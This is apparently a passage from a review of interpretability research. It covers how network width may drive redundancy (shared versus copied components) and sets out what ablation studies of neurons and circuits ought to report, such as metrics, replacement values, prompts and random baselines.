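None of these experiments varies a network's capacity. To test whether scarce capacity causes sharing and spare capacity causes copying, researchers have to train networks of several widths on the same task and repeat the removals in each. If capacity is the cause, then as width increases, removing one component should affect fewer behaviours, and destroying any one behaviour should require removing more components.

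The earlier experiments on clones in image classifiers partly follow this design, because they compared groups of neurons from a wide layer with separate networks as wide as the group. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a later account of these experiments, adds that adding neurons improved small groups much faster than widening improved the separate networks, probably because the groups were still missing features. According to *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, the clones formed gradually from the start of training.

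Results from digit-recognition networks in *Shannon observables* (2025) fit the same idea: more capacity leaves more room for redundancy, and individual neurons may be more critical when capacity is lower.

A wider network may learn additional features as well as copy existing ones, so researchers need to count both distinct features and copies, and compare networks with similar performance. In transformers, they should vary the width of the residual stream separately from the number of neurons.

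### What an ablation report should state

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that can affect the result of an ablation, including the type of component, the token positions and whether the experiment removes or restores a signal. A useful report should state at least the following:

- The metric and its value before the ablation. Yavuz recommends reporting the correct answer's original lead, because it affects how many neurons are needed to change the answer.
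- The replacement value, and whether the experiment removed or restored the signal. If the value was zero, the report should also give the result with values from comparable inputs.
- The prompts, how the clean and corrupted versions differed, and the token positions changed.
- The groups tested and how the researchers chose them, including the smallest group that changed the behaviour and the result for random groups of the same size. For circuits, the report should say whether the test kept only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of the selected components. In the study by Makou and colleagues, the second option raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

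In Yavuz's first experiment, setting 12 selected neurons to zero at the last token of ten two-option questions about capitals reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 percent. Replacing those neurons' values with values from other capital questions, or zeroing 12 random neurons, left the lead almost unchanged.
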